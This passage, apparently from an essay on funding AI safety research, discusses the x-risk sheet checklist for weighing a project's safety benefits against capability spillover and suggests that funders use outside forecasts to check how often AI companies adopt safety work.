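Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 checklist, the x-risk sheet, deals with spillover directly. Researchers fill it in for their own papers. Six of its fifteen questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers have to explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and describe one way it could hasten capabilities or bring on catastrophic risks sooner. The other four are boxes to tick:

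- The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study.
- It helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following instructions.
- It improves a skill that general intelligence or education strongly predicts in people.
- It improves safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of them.

No single answer on the checklist settles whether a project is worthwhile, and it doesn't require an estimate of the speed-up in days or a net value. This suits authors who can describe the likely side effects but can't measure them. According to one completed checklist, on training image classifiers to resist deliberately altered pictures, the method makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, but related methods have improved language models. Readers can learn from this where to look for spillover, but not how much to expect.

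The checklist would distinguish between some moonshots quite well. An automated alignment researcher would tick nearly every box, since the checklist's general goals include both "researching" and "recursive self-improvement". An emulation project might tick only one or two, because capabilities researchers don't usually record neurons. But this may make emulation look safer than it is, because the checklist covers only the project's own work.

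The checklist also relies on researchers to judge their own work, even though an unfavourable answer could lose them a grant. Funders could get an inexpensive second opinion by asking people outside each project to forecast whether a leading AI company will use something from it within five years. Coefficient Giving already has its staff forecast each grant's chance of success and check the forecasts later, so it could add this one. After a few dozen grants, a funder would have a record of how often leading AI companies use something from safety projects and how well anyone can predict it. That record would be a better basis for estimating S than the history of neuroscience.
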